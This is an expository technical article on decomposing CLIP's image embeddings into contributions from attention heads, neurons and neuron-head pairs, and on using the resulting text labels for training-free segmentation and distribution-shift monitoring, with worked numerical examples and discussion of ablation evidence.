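# Using explanations of CLIP's internal components for semantic segmentation and for detecting distribution shift

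## What CLIP computes and what the two uses ask of it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP model turns an image into a vector of 512 to 1,024 numbers and a piece of text into a vector of the same length, so that a computer can measure how well the image and text match. Researchers have since found ways to write the image vector as a sum of contributions from the network's internal parts, and to label many of those parts with words. They have used the labelled parts for semantic segmentation, which means marking which pixels of an image show which kind of thing. They have also used them to detect distribution shift, a difference between the images a system now receives and those it was built or tested on.

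### Training and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both end in a linear projection into one vector space, the joint embedding space. If *u* is the vector of an image and *v* the vector of a text, the measure of their agreement is the cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the two lengths:

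$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A training step takes a batch of *N* image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion pairings, of which 32,768 are real. The loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question (which of these texts came with it?) and each text as the reverse question. Training adjusts both encoders so that real pairs become more similar and false ones less so. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned much more slowly. Matching whole captions to whole images was enough and took less compute.

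Classification then needs no further training, so people call it zero-shot. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a dog", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. CLIP uses a learned scale factor, capped at 100 during training, to convert similarities into probabilities. If an image scores 0.28 with "dog" and 0.22 with "cat", a scale of 100 makes the odds about 400 to 1 in favour of "dog", so small differences in angle can change the probabilities a lot. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

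The template is there because a word on its own can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, uses "crane" for both the construction machine and the bird. Labeling a part of the network with a single word can create the same ambiguity. CLIP also performs poorly on some subjects, including satellite photographs and counting objects in synthetic scenes, and text labels for internal parts are unlikely to be reliable where CLIP matches text and images poorly.

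### Tokens, heads and neurons

CLIP's image encoder comes in two designs. One of them, CLIP-ViT, uses a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called an image token. ViT-L/14 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 256 image tokens. The encoder also adds a vector called the class token, which doesn't represent any patch and ends up as the output.

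The tokens pass through a stack of layers (24 in ViT-L/14), each with two blocks. The first block contains the attention heads, 16 per layer in this model. For each token, a head computes a weight for every token in the image, with the weights summing to one, and applies a linear transformation to the weighted average. The second block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately through a wide set of channels with a non-linearity. A neuron is one of those channels after the non-linearity, and it has a separate activation at every token. Each block adds its output to the tokens it received. After the last layer, the encoder projects only the class token into the joint embedding space.

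CLIP-ResNet uses an older kind of network, in which convolutional layers slide small filters over the image and shrink it step by step into a coarse grid. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) uses RN50x16 for its main experiments. This model shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so an image of 384 by 384 pixels becomes a grid of 12 by 12 locations with 3,072 channels at each. The channels are the last-layer neurons, and the 144 locations are the image tokens. The network creates a class token only after the convolutional layers, by averaging the image tokens, and then runs a single attention layer with 48 heads. This last step, called attention pooling, replaces the simple averaging in an ordinary ResNet, and its output at the class token is the image embedding.

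In both CLIP-ViT and CLIP-ResNet, each image token keeps its position in the grid, but by the late layers it may contain information from well beyond its own patch. Attention mixes information between tokens in CLIP-ViT, and stacked convolutions spread it across neighbours in CLIP-ResNet. Experiments are needed to test whether a late-layer token still describes what is visible at its position.

### What segmentation requires

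Segmentation systems are usually trained on images in which people have labelled every pixel. The loss in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014), for example, compares each pixel's predicted class with its true class. CLIP's loss compares one vector for a whole image with one vector for a whole caption. If a photograph is captioned "my dog in the park", an equally good match gives the same loss whether it comes from the dog's pixels or from the lead and the grass. CLIP therefore doesn't output pixel labels, and anyone who wants a map of the dog must recover it from inside the network. Training-free segmentation is the attempt to do this with a frozen model and a list of class names.

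Three scores recur in the tests. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right class. Intersection over union, or IoU, takes one class at a time and divides the number of pixels that are in both the predicted and the true region by the number that are in either. The mean over classes is mIoU. Suppose a dog (D) fills 4 of the 16 pixels in a tiny image, and a method predicts 6 dog pixels:

```
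 true          predicted
. . . .        . . . .
. D D .        . D D D
. D D .        . D . D
. . . .        . . . D
```

The two dog regions share 3 pixels and cover 7 in total, so the IoU for "dog" is 3/7, or 0.43. For the background, the overlap is 9 pixels and the union is 13, so the IoU is 0.69. The mIoU is the average of the two, 0.56, and the pixel accuracy is 12/16, or 0.75. A method that labels every pixel as background also has a pixel accuracy of 0.75, although it finds none of the dog, but its mIoU is only 0.375 (the average of 0 for the dog and 0.75 for the background). *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) prefers IoU to pixel accuracy because IoU counts false alarms.

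That useless method still scored 0.375, so comparing benchmarks requires knowing how many classes each one has. Some have only two, foreground and background, as in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), while others have dozens. On a test with 59 classes, a method that gives every pixel the same class cannot score above 1/59, or 1.7%. An mIoU of 40% is therefore unremarkable with two classes but may be a good result with 59.

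The third score, mean average precision (mAP), does not require a cut-off. Methods of this kind produce a heatmap, which gives each location a number for how strongly it matches the class name. Turning the heatmap into a mask requires a cut-off above which a pixel counts as "dog". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) cuts each heatmap at its own mean value for pixel accuracy, but computes mAP from the uncut heatmap. Average precision ranks the pixels from highest to lowest value, calculates at each true dog pixel the share of pixels up to that point that are dog, and averages these shares. If four pixels rank dog, grass, dog, grass, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. mAP is the mean of such average precisions. A method can score well on mAP and still produce poor masks if its ranking is good but its cut-off is bad.

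A grid of 12 by 12 tokens limits segmentation accuracy less than its coarseness suggests. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* reports the mIoU that remains when the true label maps are shrunk and enlarged again. On PASCAL VOC 2011 images, it was 86.1% after shrinking by a factor of 32 and 92.8% after shrinking by a factor of 16. Coarse tokens blur outlines, but errors at outlines lower mIoU only a little. A method that scores far below these figures on comparable images is mostly getting the classes or the rough locations wrong.

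### What detecting a shift requires

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines distribution shift as a difference between the training data and the test data in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs *X* and labels *Y*. Most authors separate two kinds. Semantic shift introduces new kinds of content, and covariate shift changes the appearance of familiar content. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. Its example of semantic shift is a vision system that is shown a bicycle but has no bicycle category, and its example of covariate shift is one that is shown familiar categories at night.

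The formal definitions vary more than the examples do. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) places semantic shift in the distribution of labels, P(Y), whereas *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) places it in the distribution of labels given the input. The two-way split also does not handle well a simpler change, in which the classes and their appearance stay the same but their proportions change. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this label shift and leaves it out of its tests because it adds nothing new to the inputs.

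Bu and Gandelsman use CLIP's labelled parts to study distribution shift in a collection of car photographs. They track how often concepts such as "yellow" and "convertible" appear from one year to the next. The collection can shift without any single photograph being unusual, because a yellow car is ordinary and only the share of yellow cars changes.

Tracking drift in a dataset means estimating how common something is across many images, while flagging an unusual image requires a yes-or-no decision about that one image. Consider a crude detector for yellow cars that fires on 80% of images with yellow cars and 10% of all others. If the share of images with yellow cars rises from 10% to 20%, the detector fires on 24% of images instead of 17%. Over 1,000 images that is 240 against 170, a difference well beyond chance. The same detector is poor at classifying single images, because fewer than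 half of the images it fires on in the original stream contain a yellow car. Averaging over many images can make a weak signal useful, provided its error rates stay constant. Success at tracking drift is therefore not evidence that the same signal can flag individual images.

Work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection concerns single images. Yang and colleagues state this explicitly and set aside anomalies that exist only at the level of a group. A detector gives each image a score for how normal it looks and flags the image if the score falls below a threshold. Suppose that one of 20 normal images scores 0.40 and the other 19 score between 0.60 and 0.90. Of 10 shifted images, six score below 0.40, two score 0.50 and two score 0.95. A threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 normal images, or 95%. It also accepts two of the 10 shifted images, so the false positive rate at a 95% true positive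 rate (FPR95) is 20%. The name confuses people because "positive" here means "normal", so a false positive is a shifted image that the detector fails to flag. Karmacharya and colleagues define FPR95 this way, but the convention is not universal.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen normal image scores higher than a randomly chosen shifted one. The example has 200 pairs of one normal and one shifted image. The six lowest shifted images score below all 20 normal ones, the two at 0.50 score below 19 each, and the two at 0.95 score below none, so the AUROC is 158/200, or 79%. Guessing gives 50%. Neither measure depends on how rare shifted images are, but their rarity matters in practice. If one image in 1,000 is shifted, a detector set to accept 95% of normal images raises about 50 false alarms for every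 shifted image present.

### The idea under test

Suppose we know that a head or neuron in CLIP responds to dogs. Its activity at each location in an image could then show where the dog is, and its total activity, averaged over a stream of images, could show how common dogs are in the stream. Neither use requires retraining the model, and both results are labelled with the word "dog", so a person monitoring the stream could learn that dogs have become more common, not just that something has changed.

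Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt began this line of work in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), which studied the attention heads and image tokens of CLIP-ViT and found heads that specialise in properties such as colour or location. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), they traced what each neuron adds to the output through later heads. Bu and Gandelsman then moved to CLIP-ResNet and studied neuron-head pairs, each of which is the path from one last-layer neuron through one pooling head to the output. Of these three works, only theirs tries both segmentation and monitoring for distribution shift.

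The obvious problem with the idea is that parts of a network are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The 2024 paper reports neurons that respond to both ships and cars. This may do little harm in segmentation, since a heatmap for "car" goes wrong only when the picture also contains a ship. But if a monitor for distribution shift tracks a part that is labelled "car" and also responds to ships, an increase in ships will register as an increase in cars.

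## How the image embedding splits into contributions from its parts

To label a head or a neuron with a word, researchers must first isolate what it adds to the image embedding. The methods for doing so use the fact that inner products distribute over sums. If an embedding *u* is a sum of vectors, *u*₁ + *u*₂ + …, then its inner product with a text vector *v* is *u*₁·*v* + *u*₂·*v* + …. Each part gets its own score for the text, and the scores add up to the score of the whole image. The difficulty is finding a sum whose terms belong to identifiable parts of the network.

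### Layers, heads and image tokens in CLIP-ViT

The final class token in CLIP-ViT is its starting value plus everything the blocks added to it along the way. Let $z_0^0$ be the starting value, $L$ the number of layers, and $\mathrm{Attn}^l$ and $\mathrm{MLP}^l$ the vectors that the two blocks of layer $l$ add to the class token. If $P$ is the matrix of the final projection, it acts on each term separately, and the embedding $M(I)$ of an image $I$ is

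$$M(I) = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,\mathrm{Attn}^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,\mathrm{MLP}^l$$

ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, which gives 49 terms. Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) call these terms direct contributions because each reaches the output without passing through a later layer.

The attention terms split further. For the class token, head $h$ of layer $l$ gives token $i$ a weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$. The index $i$ runs from 0 (the class token itself) to the number of image tokens $N$. The head also has a value-output matrix $W^{l,h}$, which combines the matrix that reads from a token with the matrix that writes the result back. If $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ as it enters the layer, then the contribution of one token through one head is

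$$c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

ViT-L/14 has 98,688 of these vectors for every image (24 layers × 16 heads × 257 tokens). Summing them over tokens gives one contribution per head, and summing them over layers and heads gives one per image token. The inner products of the token contributions with a text vector form a map of where in the image the match comes from.

The token contributions add up only to the attention part of the embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues write this sum as if it were the whole embedding, which leaves out the MLP terms and the class token's starting value. Omitting these terms doesn't follow from the algebra, and only an experiment can show whether they matter.

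### Layer normalization

The formulas so far also leave out layer normalization, which takes a token, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned vector $\gamma$ and adds a learned vector $\beta$. CLIP-ViT applies it to the tokens that enter each block. The sum still holds, because each head computes its output from normalized tokens but adds it to the class token as before.

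Many versions of CLIP-ViT apply it once more, to the finished class token just before $P$. Here it causes trouble, because $\sigma$ depends on all the terms at once. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the network, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and treat both as constants. Apart from a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the operation is then

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma} * x + \left(\beta - \frac{\mu\gamma}{\sigma}\right)$$

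where $*$ multiplies entry by entry. They absorb the factor $\gamma/\sigma$ into $P$ and divide the vector in brackets equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$.

Equal shares are only one way to make the split. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) instead subtracts each term's own mean, which works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and leaves only $\beta$ as a separate term. Both methods give the same total, but they assign slightly different contributions to individual terms, such as heads.

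Treating $\sigma$ as a constant matters more, because removing a head would change $\sigma$ and so rescale every other term. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They computed each attention head's effect on the score of the correct next word in two ways, once with the recorded $\sigma$ and once by subtracting the head's output and normalizing again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two results differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. The difference was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without layer normalization.

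The effect should be smaller when CLIP compares several class names for one image, because a change in $\sigma$ rescales everything except $\beta$ by the same factor, and cosine similarity does not depend on the embedding's overall length. The order of the individual contributions is more reliable than their sizes.

### From a neuron through the later heads

A neuron in an MLP has an activation $p_i$ at each token $i$ and adds $p_i w$ to that token, where $w$ is a vector of learned output weights. Its direct contribution to the output includes only what it adds to the class token. But a neuron that responds to wheels will often be active at the image tokens near a wheel. The direct contribution leaves out this signal, which reaches the class token only through later attention heads.

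Removing the neuron and measuring how the embedding changes would capture every route, but other neurons may compensate and hide the removed neuron's effect. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues proposed an intermediate measure, the second-order effect, which counts the routes that go from the neuron through exactly one later head to the output.

The derivation takes one substitution. A later head reads token $i$, and the neuron's share of that token is $p_i w$. Putting $p_i w$ in place of the whole token in the formula for $c_{i,l,h}$, and adding up over the later layers $l'$, their heads and all tokens, gives the second-order effect of neuron $n$ in layer $l$:

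$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L} \sum_{h} \sum_{i=0}^{N} \left(p_i\, \alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\, W^{l',h} w\right)$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a vector that depends only on the trained weights. A neuron in layer 20 of ViT-L/14 has four layers of 16 heads after it, so its second-order effect is a weighted sum of 64 fixed vectors. These vectors could all point in different directions, so experiments are needed to determine whether a single direction describes the neuron well.

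Layer normalization complicates the formula without changing this structure. Each normalization divides by a $\sigma$ that depends on the image, but this doesn't change a vector's direction, so those factors can move into the first bracket. It also adds offsets, most of which Gandelsman and colleagues treat as constant biases that drop out when they subtract a mean. The split is exact only if $\sigma$ is taken as given. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) handles normalization in a similar way but calls its split approximate, because the separated terms still share one standard deviation.

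Each head's contribution already includes the second-order effects that neurons in earlier layers have through that head. For example, the image tokens that a head in layer 22 receives contain the outputs of neurons in layers 1 to 21. Adding second-order effects to the heads' contributions would therefore count those effects twice. The second-order effects of all neurons also do not add up to the embedding, since they leave out the original image patches and every route that passes through two or more heads.

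### Neuron-head pairs in CLIP-ResNet

Each residual block in CLIP-ResNet also adds its output to its input, but then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers in the sum with zero. The ReLU comes directly after the addition in the block's code, as reproduced in Hugging Face's *clip model*.

Suppose a channel carries the value 2 into a block and the block adds −3. The ReLU turns the sum, −1, into 0. If it acted on the two values separately, it would give 2 and 0, which add up to 2. So in general, we can't divide the output between the earlier layers and the new block by treating each one separately. One could record which channels the ReLU set to zero and take that pattern as given, much as the CLIP-ViT split does with $\sigma$. But an early contribution would then have to pass through the recorded patterns of all the later blocks. Bu and Gandelsman avoid this by starting after the last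 ReLU.

Only attention pooling remains from there on. It has no MLP or layer normalization after it, and it doesn't add its output to the class token it received, so the pooled vector is the whole image embedding. Let $z_i$ now be a row of numbers, one for each last-layer neuron, at token $i$, and let $W^h$ be the value-output matrix of pooling head $h$, with one row per neuron. Then

$$M(I) = \sum_{h} \sum_{i=0}^{K} \alpha_i^h\, z_i W^h$$

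where $K$ is the number of image tokens and $\alpha_i^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $i$. Multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix means multiplying each number by the corresponding row of the matrix and adding up the results. If $z_{i,n}$ is the entry for neuron $n$ and $W^{n,h}$ is the $n$-th row of $W^h$, the contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ at token $i$ is

$$r_i^{n,h} = \alpha_i^h\, z_{i,n}\, W^{n,h}$$

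In RN50x16 this makes 147,456 neuron-head pairs (3,072 × 48) and, with 145 tokens, about 21 million separate terms per image.

Adding up over the tokens gives the contribution of a pair to the embedding:

$$r^{n,h}(I) = \left(\sum_{i=0}^{K} \alpha_i^h\, z_{i,n}\right) W^{n,h}$$

The bracket is a single number and $W^{n,h}$ is the same for every image, so a neuron-head pair can only move the embedding along one fixed line. Bu and Gandelsman present this as an experimental finding, but it follows from their formula. The restriction doesn't hold for coarser units. A neuron's total contribution combines 48 rows, one per head, and can vary in up to 48 dimensions. A head's contribution can vary in up to 64, because the layer divides its channels equally among the heads.

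A label chosen once for a pair applies to every image, because the pair's cosine similarity with a word such as "dog" always has the same size and only the strength of the contribution changes. The sign of the similarity can change in principle. Attention weights and activations after a ReLU are never negative, but the network adds a learned positional embedding to every token before pooling, and the embedding's entries can be negative.

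The positional embedding also means that $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation plus a number that doesn't depend on the image, so part of the contribution the formula assigns to a neuron would remain even if its activation were zero. The class token is an average of the image tokens, so the content at one location affects the output through both its own token and a small share of the class token. A map that uses only the image tokens leaves out the effect through the class token.

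In a copy of the CLIP code on Hugging Face, the pooling layer has value and output biases that the formula for $M(I)$ omits. Because the attention weights sum to one, these biases add the same vector to every embedding. The contributions therefore sum to the embedding minus that vector.

### An example with eight contributions

Take an image with two locations, A and B, and a tiny pooling layer with two neurons and two heads. To keep the numbers few, the example has no class token, positional embedding or biases. Neuron 1 has an activation of 4 at A and 0 at B. Neuron 2 has an activation of 2 at A and 4 at B. Head 1 gives A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25, and head 2 gives each 0.5. The rows of the value-output matrices are:

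| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The text vector for "dog" is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Each contribution is the attention weight times the activation times the row, and its score is the inner product with the text vector:

| Location | Neuron | Head | Weight × activation | Contribution | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
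| A | 1 | 1 | 0.75 × 4 = 3 | (3, 0) | 2.4 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | (0, 1.5) | 0.9 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | (−2, 2) | −0.4 |

The contributions sum to (2, 7.5), and their scores sum to 6.1. Running the layer in the ordinary way gives the same embedding. Head 1 averages the two tokens to (3, 2.5), and its matrix leaves this average unchanged. Head 2 averages the tokens to (2, 3), which its matrix turns into 2 × (1, 1) + 3 × (−1, 1) = (−1, 5). The two outputs sum to (2, 7.5), whose inner product with (0.8, 0.6) is 6.1. Dividing by the length of the embedding, 7.76, gives a cosine similarity of 0.79.

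The same eight scores answer different questions, depending on which ones are added together:

| Add up over | What remains | Scores for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| neurons and heads | a map over locations | A 5.9, B 0.2 |
| locations and neurons | a score per head | head 1: 3.9, head 2: 2.2 |
| locations and heads | a score per neuron | neuron 1: 5.2, neuron 2: 0.9 |
| locations | a score per neuron-head pair | 1 and 1: 2.4; 1 and 2: 2.8; 2 and 1: 1.5; 2 and 2: −0.6 |

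Neuron 2 adds 1.5 to the score for "dog" through head 1 and subtracts 0.6 through head 2. Its total of 0.9 makes it look almost irrelevant and doesn't show these opposite effects, which is the reason to score each neuron-head pair separately. A neuron's activation can also differ from its contribution. Neuron 2 is twice as active at B as at A, so B would look brighter in a picture of its activations, but it contributes 0.7 towards "dog" at A and only 0.2 at B.

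### What the sum takes for granted

All three splits treat the attention weights as fixed, although the components help determine them. A head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from the class token with a key vector from every token. In CLIP-ResNet, a more active neuron therefore changes the query and the keys as well as the content that the head passes on, but the sum includes only the neuron's effect on the content.

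In the example, subtracting the contributions of neuron 1 lowers the score from 6.1 to 0.9, a loss of 5.2. Suppose that neuron 1 causes head 1 to attend to location A, and that without it the head's attention weights become 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Neuron 2 then contributes (0, 3.5) through head 1 instead of (0, 2.5), so the score falls only to 1.5 and the true loss is 4.6. With other numbers, the error could be much larger, or the subtraction could underestimate the loss. In the 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues say they did not study how neurons affect later queries and keys.

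Work on language models suggests that failing to explain the attention weights can be a serious omission. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) revisited earlier analyses of Claude models that had also held these weights fixed. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The earlier analysis correctly traced the answer to the first "Sally" but didn't explain why the model attended to that word. For many prompts, they write, the missing information makes such an analysis useless. Their remedy is to break down the attention scores, which the network then turns into weights. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so if both are sums of labelled parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts. None of the three CLIP papers breaks down attention scores in this way.

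A head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight it places on something new in the images leaves less for the rest. A drift monitor could therefore show a fall in the contribution of a pair labelled "car" because the head attends to a new kind of background, even if cars are as common and as visible as before.

CLIP-ViT has an additional gap, because its heads sit in many layers and later layers process the output of earlier ones. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) analyses the same kind of direct score in language models and ranks three sources of error by severity for heads in early layers. The mildest is rescaling by the final normalization, which hardly affects the order of the heads. Later attention heads are worse, because they can amplify a contribution or cancel it, so the direct score may even have the wrong sign. Later MLPs are worst,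 because they can turn an output that looks irrelevant into one that supports the answer, and no linear score can detect this beforehand. Attention pooling in CLIP-ResNet avoids these errors because no layers follow it, but its split starts at the last-layer neurons and can't explain why any of them is active.

The inner product that scores a contribution also differs from the cosine similarity that CLIP uses. Suppose that another component added (4, 15) to the embedding in the example. That is twice the existing embedding, so neither the embedding's direction nor its cosine similarity with any text would change. The component would still get a score of 12.2 for "dog", twice that of everything else together. *READ* (2026) describes this problem in a video model whose classifier also responds only to direction. The part of that classifier's vector that scores only changes in length made up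 32 to 44% of it. To solve the problem, the paper gradually adds each block's contribution and averages the score's sensitivity along the way. For CLIP, the problem matters most when someone uses the size of a contribution to decide how important a component is.

This split would be just as exact for a CLIP-ResNet with random weights, although its neuron-head pairs would mean nothing. The embedding can also be split exactly using units other than neurons. In each head of the example, one could replace the two neurons with their sum and their difference, and the two rows with half their sum and half their difference. This would change the eight contributions without changing the embedding. There are infinitely many such replacements, so any reason to prefer neurons must come from how the trained network behaves.

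The same doubt applies to attention heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tests small transformers on artificial sequences in which several hidden factors change independently, so the right computation is known in advance. The trained models do not have to give each factor its own heads, because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's attention weights into learned subcomponents and finds that most of those that set queries and keys have some weight in every head of their layer. The paper treats this as indirect evidence, since a subcomponent can have weight in a head without doing anything important there. Both results are compatible with CLIP having heads for colour or location. But if a computation does run across several heads, splitting it by head will produce pieces that add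 up exactly to the whole but individually have no sensible label.

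## Ablation and reconstruction experiments on the parts and their text labels

The split into contributions would be exact for any network, so it can't show which contributions matter or whether a word fits the part it labels. To find out which contributions matter, researchers replace them with something simpler and measure how far zero-shot accuracy falls. Testing whether the words fit takes a different kind of experiment, and there are fewer of those.

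### Mean-ablation in CLIP-ViT

Mean-ablation replaces a component's contribution with its average over many images. This removes only the part of the contribution that differs between images. Ablating a component that adds the same large vector to every embedding therefore changes nothing, which is reasonable because such a vector can't help distinguish images.

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the direct contributions of all MLP blocks. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L-14, from 77.95% to 76.30% in the larger ViT-H-14, and from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smaller ViT-B-16. They then ablated the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first, and accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four. When they ablated the MLPs together with the attention heads' contributions from the class token, ViT-L-14 still scored 73.87%. So a map built only from the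 image tokens' contributions omits little that matters for classification.

These experiments concern only direct contributions. Mean-ablating those of the MLPs does not remove the MLPs' influence on what the late heads receive.

### How TEXTSPAN labels a head

TEXTSPAN, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues wrote for labelling heads, looks for a short list of descriptions that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output. It works greedily:

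1. Collect the head's contributions for a set of images. Encode a large pool of candidate descriptions, and project their vectors into the space that the contributions span.
2. Take the inner product of every description with every contribution, and choose the description whose inner products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove the chosen direction from all contributions and all descriptions. If *r* is the chosen vector, each vector *c* becomes $c - \frac{c \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r$.
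4. Return to step 2 until the list has the desired length.

Suppose that a head's contributions for four images, after subtracting their mean, are (4, 1), (−4, −1), (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "sunset" at (0.8, 0.6) and "sky" at (0, 1). Their inner products with the contributions have variances of 8.5, 7.3 and 2.5, so TEXTSPAN selects "red" first. Removing that direction leaves contributions of (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, −2) and (0, 2), and shortens "sunset" to (0, 0.6). The variances are now 0.9 for "sunset" and 2.5 for "sky", so TEXTSPAN selects "sky" second. "Sunset" initially had a variance close to that of "red", but "red" had already accounted for most of what "sunset" would explain.

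From the second round on, the algorithm uses only what remains of each description after removing what it shares with the earlier choices. In the example, the remainders of "sunset" and "sky" point in the same direction and would explain the same variance. The algorithm picks "sky" because its remainder is longer. This preference is probably sensible, because it favours words that lost little of their meaning to the earlier choices, but it means that the algorithm doesn't quite maximise explained variance, which is its stated goal.

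ChatGPT wrote the 3,498 sentences used as candidate labels. After a first round of results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked it for more examples of the patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. A head with one colour among its labels could then get several, so some of the lists look tidy partly because of how the pool was built.

One experiment tested the descriptions by replacing the output of each head in the last four layers of ViT-L-14 with its projection onto the descriptions chosen for that head, and ablating everything else. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the intact model. This is weak evidence for the descriptions, because almost any 60 different directions in a head's output space would preserve most of its output. The model has 1,024 channels per token, shared among 16 heads, so each head's output can vary in only 64 directions,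 apart from small normalization terms. Better evidence is that the sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length tested, from 10 to 60 per head.

The labels of some heads are uniform. The first five descriptions for head 8 of layer 22 are all of photos with a single letter, and those for head 1 of the same layer are of an arch, a triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Other lists have no obvious theme. The list for head 4 of layer 21 includes dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right description, or that several heads may have a role only in combination. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

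### Orthogonal matching pursuit for neurons and pairs

For a neuron or a neuron-head pair, researchers first reduce the component to a single vector *r*, and then look for words that add up to it. In their 2024 work on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues took *r* to be the first principal component of the neuron's second-order effects, which is the direction in which those effects vary most, computed from the images where they are largest. They then used orthogonal matching pursuit to write

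$$r \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \gamma_j v_j$$

where the $v_j$ are text vectors and the $\gamma_j$ are weights. The algorithm picks the text whose vector has the largest inner product with *r*, ignoring the sign, and subtracts as much of it as brings the remainder closest to zero. It picks the text that best matches the remainder, recalculates the weights of all texts chosen so far, and repeats until it has *m* texts.

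For *r* = (2, 1) and the same three words as before, the inner products are 2 for "red", 2.2 for "sunset" and 1 for "sky", so "sunset" comes first. The remainder is (0.24, −0.32), which matches "sky" best, with a negative sign. Recalculating both weights gives *r* = 2.5 × "sunset" − 0.5 × "sky", which is exact. But *r* also equals 2 × "red" + 1 × "sky". The minus sign in the first decomposition only corrects for the excess of sky in "sunset". It doesn't mean that the component pushes embeddings away from "sky", since its inner product with "sky" is positive. Published labels have negative weights too. For example, one pair in CLIP-ResNet has "butterfly" with a weight of +2.64 and "roses" with −1.17, and the second weight alone doesn't show that the pair pushes embeddings away from "roses".

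Gandelsman and colleagues tried lists of 4 to 128 texts per neuron, taken from pools of 10,000 or 30,000 common words or about 28,000 image descriptions. When they rebuilt all the neurons of a layer from these lists, accuracy came close to the original with 128 texts per neuron. But a weighted sum of 128 vectors has a lot of freedom to fit a vector of 512 numbers, and they compared the pools only with one another, not with random vectors. The result also doesn't show that the first three or four texts on a list, the ones people read, describe the neuron well.

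### How much of a component one direction captures

A single label best suits a component that always moves the embedding along the same line. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this for neurons in ViT-B-32, a CLIP-ViT with 12 layers. Ablating the second-order effects of one whole layer lowered accuracy most in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Accuracy changed little when they ablated each neuron's effect only on the images where it was small, but dropped clearly when they ablated it on only the 100 images where it was largest. They conclude that each neuron's effect is significant for less than 2% of images.

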